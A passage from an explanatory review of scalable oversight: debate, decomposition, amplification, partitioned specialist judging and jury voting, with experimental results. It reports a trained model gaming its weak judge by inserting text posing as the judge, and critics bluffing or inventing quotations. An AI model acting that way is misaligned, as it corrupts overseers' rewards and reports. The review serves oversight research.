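| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate was more accurate and quicker, though the difference in accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.04). Human debate was also the only arrangement in which the average judge did better than someone who answered "50%" at the start. Judges in human debates saw on average only 3.5% of the story, so the debates were not simply showing them the whole text piece by piece.

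GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued alone for the right one. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Debate is a weak test of the judge when the debaters can't argue well for a wrong answer.

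This result doesn't directly contradict Parrish and colleagues', because Michael and colleagues changed several things at once, including what they compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues compared it with the judge's own reading of the story, while Michael and colleagues compared it with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Debate could easily beat such an adviser and still be no better than reading the story.

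#### Differences between the judges

Michael and colleagues' judges varied a good deal in accuracy. The top two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is probably luck. If the top two judged 18 debates each, a judge of average skill would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect record. At most eight people could have judged that many, so two perfect records would be fairly unlikely by luck alone. This is some evidence that judges differ in skill, though the researchers didn't test what the best two had in common.

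They also looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts in human debates, of which there were about 24. A verdict could have several causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. Rhetoric and style were to blame in only 8%. Avoiding some of these errors takes a more careful judge rather than a cleverer one, and a rule against stopping after one round would prevent others.

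### AI debaters and wider gaps in knowledge

In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported better results with language models as the debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of up to 88% for non-expert human judges, again on questions about a hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy in this kind of experiment shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters finding the relevant passage, which is useful but different from helping someone judge an argument that is too hard for her.

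A team at New York University tried to test the harder case, in which judges lack the relevant skill, not just access to the text. Five people who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. In some sessions two AI models argued for different outputs, and in others a single model argued for one output, which was the wrong one half the time. The judges were used to debates because they had taken part in Khan and colleagues' experiments. They also had a search engine, but visited fewer than one website per session on average.

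The team gave up after two pilots of ten debates and ten consultancies each. On easy questions the models couldn't argue competently for the wrong output, and on hard questions they made too many mistakes on both sides. The non-programmers did so well with a single adviser that there was little deception for debate to correct. The team did not count this as a failure of debate, which seems right. But it leaves almost no evidence about how well people judge debaters much more skilled than they are, which is the case debate is meant for. Today's models are far better at programming than those of 2024 and could probably make a much stronger case for a wrong output, so the experiment is well worth repeating.

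### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people are more likely to have prior views than on a science fiction story. From about 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against published research.

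| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise its 15.2-point advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges (71.1% versus 55.9%), but about half of that gap exists because consultancy made those judges less accurate. Among the sceptics, debate's 4.7-point advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant.

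Consultancy did harm mostly when the adviser contradicted a judge who had been right. Mainstream judges kept their correct answer in 39.5% of these sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. People who generally trust scientific authorities may also be quicker to trust an adviser that cites papers, though Rahman and colleagues didn't test this. In a debate, the second model could reply to a misleading citation. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all their debates, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancies.

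The two groups were about equally accurate to begin with, so this experiment tests the effect of opinions more than the effect of ability. It is evidence against the fear that a judge with strong prior beliefs would reward whichever debater flattered them. However, these debaters had not been trained to win, and the fear may still be justified for debaters that have been.

Debates with human judges have produced mixed but mostly favourable results. One of the worst results came from Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, in which judges could neither ask questions nor see the original story. Irving and colleagues had warned that debate needs some evidence that can't be a lie. If two debaters see a coin land and the judge doesn't, she can't learn from their arguments whether it was heads. Michael and colleagues' judges had verified quotations to rely on, which may have mattered as much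 as the judges' ability.

### Varying the strength of the judge

To test for a threshold, researchers need judges of differing ability on the same questions. They have mainly used AI models, because a model is cheap and its ability is easy to change. All the judges in the following experiments are models.

Irving and colleagues ran the first such test in 2018. Their judge was a small image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit, named different digits as the answer and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The weaker, four-pixel judge gained more, although the debater who named the wrong digit played nearly as well as possible.

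Debate removed most of the judge's scattered mistakes, but the errors that remained were systematic. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater couldn't show that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to the blank space where an 8 would have a line.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge debates between stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments, and weak or absent where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

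Engels and colleagues (2025) tested four oversight games and measured how success varied with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate succeeded more often than the other three games at a given gap, but success in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger. A judge's ability relative to the debaters evidently matters. Because success fell steadily rather than at a threshold, a judge who is good enough for this year's models may not be good enough for next year's.

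#### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some judges and not others. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers did not tell the models to argue for anything false.

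The last column shows the change in macro-F1. This score averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge could solve itself | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
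| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |

The three successful pairs improved in the way that is most useful for training. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before.

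Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped the judge under two conditions. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain which pairs succeeded, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight and still benefited. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also did much less checking of their own with a critic, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were a witness's testimony. People defer to AI advice in a similar way.

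Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show whether missing just one would be enough to spoil a debate. Removing the later rounds, in which the two sides reply to each other, made no measurable difference. For these models, nearly all the benefit of debate seems to have come from one good critique.

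#### Training against a weak judge

Unlike those debaters, the ones in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) learned from the judge's verdicts. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge's approval was the only measure of correctness in the reward, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

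When the model argued alone, it learned to exploit the judge by inserting passages written as if by the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as at the start. The model's accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and training on the correct answers.

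Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was more accurate with one critique than with no debate, and more accurate still when the solver could reply to the critique. With that reply, it was about as accurate as the stronger judge with one critique. In preliminary tests, adding the reply did not help the stronger judge.

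The weaker judge gained more from a longer debate, which is roughly the opposite of what the threshold conjecture would suggest. In the transcripts, however, the critic facing the weakened judge often bluffed, invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver answered in capital letters and bold type. The extra round helped partly by correcting dishonesty that the debate had encouraged.

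Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the critic's critiques. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the judge found them convincing whether or not the solution was wrong, and the critic won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

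### Does the evidence fit a threshold?

Clear evidence of a threshold in judge ability would be debate lowering the accuracy of weak judges and raising that of strong ones, on the same questions and with the same debaters. No experiment described here found that. Elasky and colleagues' three programming pairs come closest, because debate helped the strongest judge and made no difference to the two weaker ones. That would fit a threshold somewhere between solving 59% and 65% of the problems. But both logic judges solved a far smaller share of their problems and gained as much from debate as the strongest programming judge, so any threshold must differ between subjects, as Irving and Askell feared. Three pairs of models from two families are also too few to locate a threshold.

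The evidence for the half of the conjecture that predicts harm is weaker when the debaters are untrained. Debate left the unsuccessful pairs about as accurate as before, and Parrish and colleagues' judges lost only two or three points, which could be chance. The harm appears when training gives a debater thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge did well with 100-word critiques but badly when critiques could be any length.

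If this is right, the threshold depends on how much the debaters have trained to exploit the judge and on what the rules let them do. A developer would therefore have to test its judges with debaters trained against those judges or a good imitation of them.

A judge's willingness and skill in checking claims seem to matter most, and these are closer to judging skill than to expertise. But nobody in these experiments tested whether human judges' expertise, reasoning or habits of checking predicted how much debate helped them, so we can't yet conclude that a developer should choose human judges who are good at checking. Michael and colleagues' best judges might have had more expertise, reasoned better or checked claims more often.

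### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice, an auditor, knows from a company's bank balance that its accounts overstate its profits, but can't check all 100 of its subsidiaries. Bob defends the accounts with 100 statements, one for each subsidiary. Only one is false, and Alice doesn't know which. If she has to pick one to challenge, there is a 99% chance that she picks a true one, in which case the judge correctly finds nothing wrong with it and declares Bob the winner.

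Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The conclusion is false, but no one can find the flaw with reasonable effort, even with the debaters' help. Bob may not know where it is either, so questioning him wouldn't help. A more expert or more intelligent judge would examine the statement about the chosen subsidiary more competently but still reach the same wrong verdict, and for arguments like this, that is true at any level of judging ability.

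The prime-counting debate avoided the problem because Bob could tell at every step which of Alice's two figures was too high. The proof example relied on a similar assumption, that Alice could find the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long. Irving and colleagues had her name that mistake so that she couldn't object to one line after another until the judge got tired.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a way round this. One system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it down into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one the judge can check.

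In the accounts example, the estimator could say that each subsidiary's figures have a 99% chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge shouldn't accept the conclusion. To win, the prover must find a subsidiary for which 99% is too high or too low. It can't do this reliably if it knows no better than the estimator where the errors are, so not knowing where the flaw is no longer protects it as it did in an ordinary debate.

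The method can put honest provers at a disadvantage. If each subsidiary's figures had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 were right would be about 90%. The verdict on the whole company would then depend on the difference between 99% and 99.9%, which nobody may be able to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers only claims with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. An honest prover might do better to offer the bank's records, the tax returns and an independent stock count, each of which supports the total by itself. Some true claims may have no stable argument, so an honest prover would lose.

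None of the experiments above tested prover-estimator debate with human judges. Its judges would have to decide whether a probability is too high, and Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge.

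## Decomposition: splitting a judgement into smaller ones

Some outputs are hard to judge mainly because they are long. Suppose an AI has written an 80-page report concluding that a new way of prioritising patients made a hospital's emergency department safer. One person would need weeks to check it and might forget details from the early pages before reaching the end.

In decomposition, someone breaks the report into, say, 19 claims, such as "the average wait fell by 20 minutes", and asks a different person to judge each one using only the relevant pages. A twentieth person sees the list of claims without the evidence, assumes they are all true, and decides whether the conclusion follows. The developer then uses a rule to combine the 20 verdicts. The strictest rule is to reject the report if anyone rejects their part.

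Nobody has to understand the whole report, and the person who checks the waiting times doesn't need to know any medicine. If every part is easy enough, a group of ordinary judges could check work that would otherwise need an exceptional judge.

### Iterated amplification

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano applies the same idea to answering questions. Suppose an AI assistant can't work out alone whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but a person helps it by asking smaller questions. She asks how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms). She compares the two amounts and concludes that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

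Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification:

1. The model starts out answering at random, so the person answers the easy questions herself and the model learns to copy her.
2. She splits harder questions into easy ones, gives those to the model and combines its answers.
3. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
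4. She uses the improved model to help with questions that are harder still, and the cycle repeats.

A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that she doesn't have to do it millions of times. At each stage, the person and several copies of the first model together do slightly better than that model alone, so it can learn from their answers.

If every question leads to ten smaller ones for six rounds, the answer to the original question depends on more than a million others. If all goes well, the trained model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would have answered.

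Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions for ordinary training. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers say their results don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

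### How able the person must be

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as a modified version of iterated amplification. The threshold of ability they conjectured for debate would have a counterpart in amplification. A person above it could always find sub-questions that are easier than the original and tell whether the answers settle it, so each round would extend what she and the model can do. A person below it would often choose sub-questions that are no easier, or leave out one that matters. The model would learn these mistakes, and at some point further rounds would stop helping.

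The hope is that many people are above the threshold, and that enough small steps from there can lead to almost any answer. According to *Towards formalizing universality*, the prospects of both amplification and debate seem to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

A large and patient enough team could run any computer program by hand, because each operation is simple enough to do with pencil and paper. This is a reason to think that a team could make a hard judgement by splitting it into smaller ones. But somebody has to know which program to run, so the comparison shows that a team can follow a known method, not that it can find a method none of its members could have thought of.

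Christiano calls anything that permanently limits the process an obstruction. Formally, an obstruction divides all possible levels of performance into a lower and an upper group, so that no round of amplification moves performance from the lower group to the upper one. He suggests that researchers look for obstructions and for ways around them at the same time.

### Insights that may not divide

The online post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggests that mathematical intuition might be such an obstruction. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", an imaginary team in which each person can pass questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights.

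In one anecdote, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find that house's number and the number of houses on the street. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. When someone asked how, he said he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the problem. According to the post, people reasoning in explicit verbal steps probably couldn't reproduce this, however many of them there were.

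One commenter in the discussion replied that the story exaggerates the mystery. If the street has n houses and the special one is number x, then x² = n(n + 1)/2. This can be rewritten as Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. An experienced mathematician might see the connection within a minute. The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes that Ramanujan worked them out step by step.

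This makes Ramanujan less mysterious but doesn't fully answer the objection. A mathematician who sees the connection in a minute has personally spent thousands of hours on similar problems. It is much less obvious that a thousand people with an hour's experience each would see it.

For judging AI outputs, the more important reply is that checking an insight can be far easier than having it. The answer to the puzzle is house 204 in a street of 288, because the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. Ten people who had never heard of a continued fraction could divide up the additions and confirm this in an afternoon. The post itself says that explicit reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, nearly all of which mathematicians have since proved.

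But an AI's answer may not come with anything so easy to check. A comment on the post points out that the team might then have to work out how the AI reached its answer, which could take vastly more effort than the AI took to produce it.

Christiano himself gives a harder example, in which a team has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. Nobody could learn the theory in a day, so the team would have to write correct sentences about something no member understands. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

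Judgements that rely on skills people can't put into words are similarly hard to split up. A radiologist may have learned from thousands of whole scans to recognise a tumour without being able to say how she does it. If 100 equally good radiologists each see one small square of a scan, they may all miss the tumour. Christiano describes an extreme case in which a person has memorised a random yes or no for every possible string of digits, and can recall each answer only after hearing the whole string. A procedure too short to read out the string can't recover the answer, however often it is repeated. Cleverer colleagues wouldn't help either, because the answers follow no pattern.

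### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

Experiments can test whether people can divide up real tasks. Ought, a research non-profit, called its work on this "factored cognition". Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* considers how to combine workers who each have 15 minutes for a short task. Together, the workers would pursue goals ranging from explaining a character's behaviour in a book to writing a paper that substantially advances a field.

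Ought's experiment on judging arguments was much more modest. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender. The employee then supported the claim with several smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations from the review. Another employee added quotations that counted against each step.

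Each judge saw only one step of the review. Some saw a smaller claim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the smaller ones, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller ones were. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

Ought also tested two simpler versions, in which judges saw the main claim alone or the main claim with quotations but no smaller claims. After seeing the data, it chose a separate pass mark for each version, aiming for few false acceptances.

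| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The argument, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

When each judge saw only one step, a few lines long, the combined verdicts separated true claims from false ones with a d′ of about 1.5, slightly better than judge A in the earlier table. But with so few claims, one more false acceptance would have reduced d′ to about 1.2. The experiment also doesn't show that splitting the argument into smaller claims helped, because the results with quotations alone were nearly as good.

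The method's accuracy also depended heavily on the rule for accepting a claim. The best setting in the last row took nearly the lowest estimate that anyone gave for each step and rejected the claim if that estimate was below 23%, so in effect one strong sceptic was enough to reject a claim. Accuracy fell to just under 60% with a more moderate rule, and to 55% with another that used the middle estimate for each step. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most of the false claims and sub-claims an average estimate above 50%.

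Ought acknowledges the experiment's weaknesses. The people who wrote the claims also wrote the arguments, chose claims that suited the format, and knew what the experiment was for. Some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. Ought also didn't compare more able judges with less able ones, so the experiment can't show whether dividing the work makes individual ability less important.

### How errors build up

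A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over many steps. If 20 people each judge their part of the hospital report correctly 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Accuracy at each step | All right after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
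| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Decomposition can therefore make small differences between judges matter more. On a single question, a judge who is right 98% of the time is hard to tell from one who is right 99% of the time. Over 20 steps, the first has a 67% chance of getting every step right and the second has an 82% chance. So ability can still matter when the steps are easy, unless they are so easy that almost nobody gets them wrong.

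How much harm a mistake does depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. Under the strict rule, most individual mistakes lead to the rejection of good work. A sound report passes only if all 20 people are right, so a third of sound reports fail. A report with one false claim passes only about 1.4% of the time, because its checker must miss the mistake and nobody else can raise a false alarm. Ought's results had the same pattern, with judges accepting only one false claim but rejecting 14 of the 24 true ones.

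Rejecting good work is often safer than accepting bad work. But training a model on verdicts that lean toward rejection would probably discourage it from writing detailed reports, because each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm.

In iterated amplification, a wrong answer to a sub-question can corrupt the answers that depend on it. If the assistant says that 20 kilograms of sugar dissolve in a litre of water, a person comparing sugar with salt will conclude that sugar is more than 50 times as soluble. She might notice that this is absurd, but only if she already knows something about sugar. Having several judges repeat each step can remove random errors but not shared ones, which are especially likely when the judges are copies of a single model.

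### Errors between the parts

Even perfect checkers can approve a bad report if the mistake shows only when their parts are read together. Suppose one checker correctly confirms that a hospital's average wait fell by 20 minutes, and another correctly confirms that, in the same month, the hospital stopped counting patients who left before seeing a doctor. Together, these facts suggest that the wait may not have fallen at all, since the patients who left had often waited longest. Anyone who read both parts might notice this, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but each checker reads only one.

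The twentieth person, who sees the list of claims, could catch the problem if both facts are on it and she thinks to connect them. But 19 claims make 171 pairs and 969 groups of three to check, and a fact that seemed unimportant may not be on the list. Her part of the procedure needs an able judge the most, and probably one who knows how hospitals collect their figures.

Missing context caused many of the errors in Ought's experiment. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, which looked plausible because the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Hints scattered through the review made clear that the critic meant immature adults, but no short quotation could show this. According to Ought, a claim might seem more than 60% likely given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

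In other arguments, the conclusion did not follow from the smaller claims. In one, the main claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The smaller claims were that the film was political and that the critic was excited to see it spread. Judges accepted the conclusion, but the critic was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The person arguing against the claim could reply only with quotations, and no quotation showed that the inference was faulty.

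With the more moderate pass mark, judges accepted nine false claims. Ought concluded that in eight of these cases the judges had missed that key evidence was absent. When true claims failed, it was often because the evidence for them was a tone that built up over a paragraph and disappeared when someone cut the paragraph into sentences.

Ought proposed larger trees with simpler steps, and rebuttals that could include arguments, not just quotations. Both might help, but Ought hadn't tested them, and more steps mean more chances for error. Giving each judge more context would reduce errors that arise between parts, but it would divide the work less.

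### Specialists who only rule answers out

Another approach lets each expert see the whole case but asks a much narrower question about it. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at the AI conference ICLR 2026) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such judgements.

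Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the correct answer is known, and if not, one wrong answer is ruled out. The researchers then check how often the model chose an answer that a specialist had ruled out.

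Let A be the model's accuracy. On the questions where a specialist said no, there are two cases:

- If the model is right, which happens with probability A, its answer can't be the one ruled out.
- If the model is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers. The specialist was equally likely to rule out any of these, so the chance of a match is 1/(K − 1).

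The rate r at which the model picks a ruled-out answer is therefore

r = (1 − A)/(K − 1),  which gives  A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options and a rate of 10%, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. The researchers measured this accuracy without knowing the right answer to any of those questions.

The price is precision, because one ruled-out answer carries less information than a correct one. To match the precision of n correct answers, the researchers need

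n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

ruled-out ones. With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, this is nearly four times as many. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many.

A developer would use both the confirmed and the ruled-out answers. On 400 questions with four options each, specialists should say yes to about 100 and no to about 300. If the model's accuracy is 70%, an estimate from the confirmed answers alone is typically off by 4.6 percentage points, and one from the ruled-out answers alone by 5.2. A weighted average of the two estimates is typically off by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 if the developer knew all 400 correct answers.

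#### What the method assumes

The derivation requires that every question have exactly one right answer, that this answer be on the list, and that the specialist be chosen at random. If specialists could pick which answer to reject, they would probably pick the least plausible one. The model would seldom have chosen that answer, so it would look better than it is.

The specialists' answers must also be right. If they always recognise cases outside their fields but wrongly reject 10% of the cases inside them, then on 400 questions with four options they would reject about 10 correct answers and 300 wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time would have chosen the rejected answer in about 37 of those 310 cases, and the formula would give its accuracy as 64%.

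Errors that the specialists share with the model would instead make the model look more accurate than it is. If a cardiologist and the model both mistake a lung disease for a heart disease, she says yes and the model gets credit for a wrong answer.

#### What the researchers tested

Yin and colleagues used existing questions with known answers and simulated the specialists' replies. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, estimates of the model's accuracy from 300 ruled-out answers averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its score on the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the average was one point off, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. The method did worst on a task that involved sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. It estimated accuracy at 11% from ruled-out answers and 19% from a small set of correct answers,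 and neither estimate was precise.

The researchers also used the estimated accuracy as the score for a program that searched for better ways to organise a model's work, such as having it review its own answers. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, medical abstracts and a mathematics test. This suggests that "no" answers carry enough information to guide an automatic search.

The specialists in these tests were all simulated and never made a mistake, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real cardiologists can reliably say that a case isn't theirs. That may be difficult for the cases that matter most, such as a heart attack that looks like indigestion.

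#### The skill it still needs

The method requires much less of each expert than a full diagnosis does, but it doesn't work with laypeople. Each specialist needs deep knowledge of one field and has to know where that field ends. Someone also has to write a complete list of answers and match each to the right specialist, which takes broad knowledge that the specialists may each lack.

The result describes the model's average accuracy and is little help in judging any single answer. When a model gives a wrong answer to a four-option question, one randomly chosen specialist has a one in four chance of ruling it out and the same chance of confirming the right answer instead. This check would therefore miss half of the model's wrong answers. A hospital checking one patient's diagnosis would do better to ask the specialist in the field that the model named, or all four specialists.

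Yin and colleagues suggest the method could also help with software faults with an unknown cause, since the engineers for each component could say whether the fault is in theirs. But some faults occur only when two components that each work properly exchange data in different formats. Every engineer could then truthfully say the fault isn't in their component, and the list of components wouldn't include the real cause.

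## Several judges: voting, weighting and discussion

Redundancy gives several people the same part of a judgement, instead of a different part each as in decomposition, and combines their verdicts, usually by majority. If seven people check a claim and two misread it, the other five can outvote them, and nobody has to know in advance who will make the mistake.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an odd number n of judges vote on it. Each judge is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is then right with probability

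P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If three judges are each right 65% of the time, all three are right 27.5% of the time and exactly two are right 44.4% of the time, so the majority is right about 72% of the time.

Adding judges raises P towards 100% if p is above 50% and lowers it towards zero if p is below 50%. This threshold is mathematically proven for voting. Irving and Askell conjectured in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate has a similar threshold.

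If judges' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of seven judges who are each right 65% of the time would be right 80% of the time, and a majority vote of 17 would be right 90% of the time. People who are right 65% of the time are usually much easier to find than people who are right 80% or 90% of the time, so a developer could then often do without exceptional judges.

### When judges make the same mistakes

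Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose judges are right 76.25% of the time on four fifths of the items but only 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those answers have a confident tone that misleads most people. Each judge is still right 65% of the time overall.

| Number of judges | Majority accuracy, independent mistakes | Majority accuracy, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
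| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% |
| 7 | 80% | 76% |
| 15 | 89% | 79% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80% |

The majority can never be right more than 80% of the time, however many judges vote. Adding judges lowers accuracy on the difficult fifth of the items, from 20% with one judge to about 3% with a majority of seven. The size of the majority doesn't help identify these errors, because an average of 5.6 of the seven judges agree on the wrong answer on difficult items, slightly more than the 5.3 who agree on the right answer on the other items.

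It doesn't take much correlation to do this. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges of whether answers are correct, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's combined error:

variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the blind-spot example ρ is only about 0.22. Seven judges therefore reduce the variance as much as three independent ones would, and no panel can do better than four or five independent ones.

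Good AI judges seem to make highly correlated judgments. In *SLMJury*, the best single model was right 89.55% of the time, compared with 89.61% for the best of ten three-model juries, which cost three times as much. Debate between models never produced a better result than the strongest model in the group.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an even greater overlap in errors. On 82 of 83 items that the judging model Jev Choice got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three larger language models was the same wrong answer. However, when four models agree with one another but not with the answer key, the key may be wrong, so the true overlap could be smaller. No jury in the study was significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the datasets.

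People can make the same mistakes because a case is hard or because they had the same training. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* simulates judgement within a company, giving each person a level of skill and each case a level of difficulty, then adding an influence common to everyone with the same training. A panel of specialists from one field may therefore gain less from voting than a panel whose members are equally accurate but have different backgrounds.

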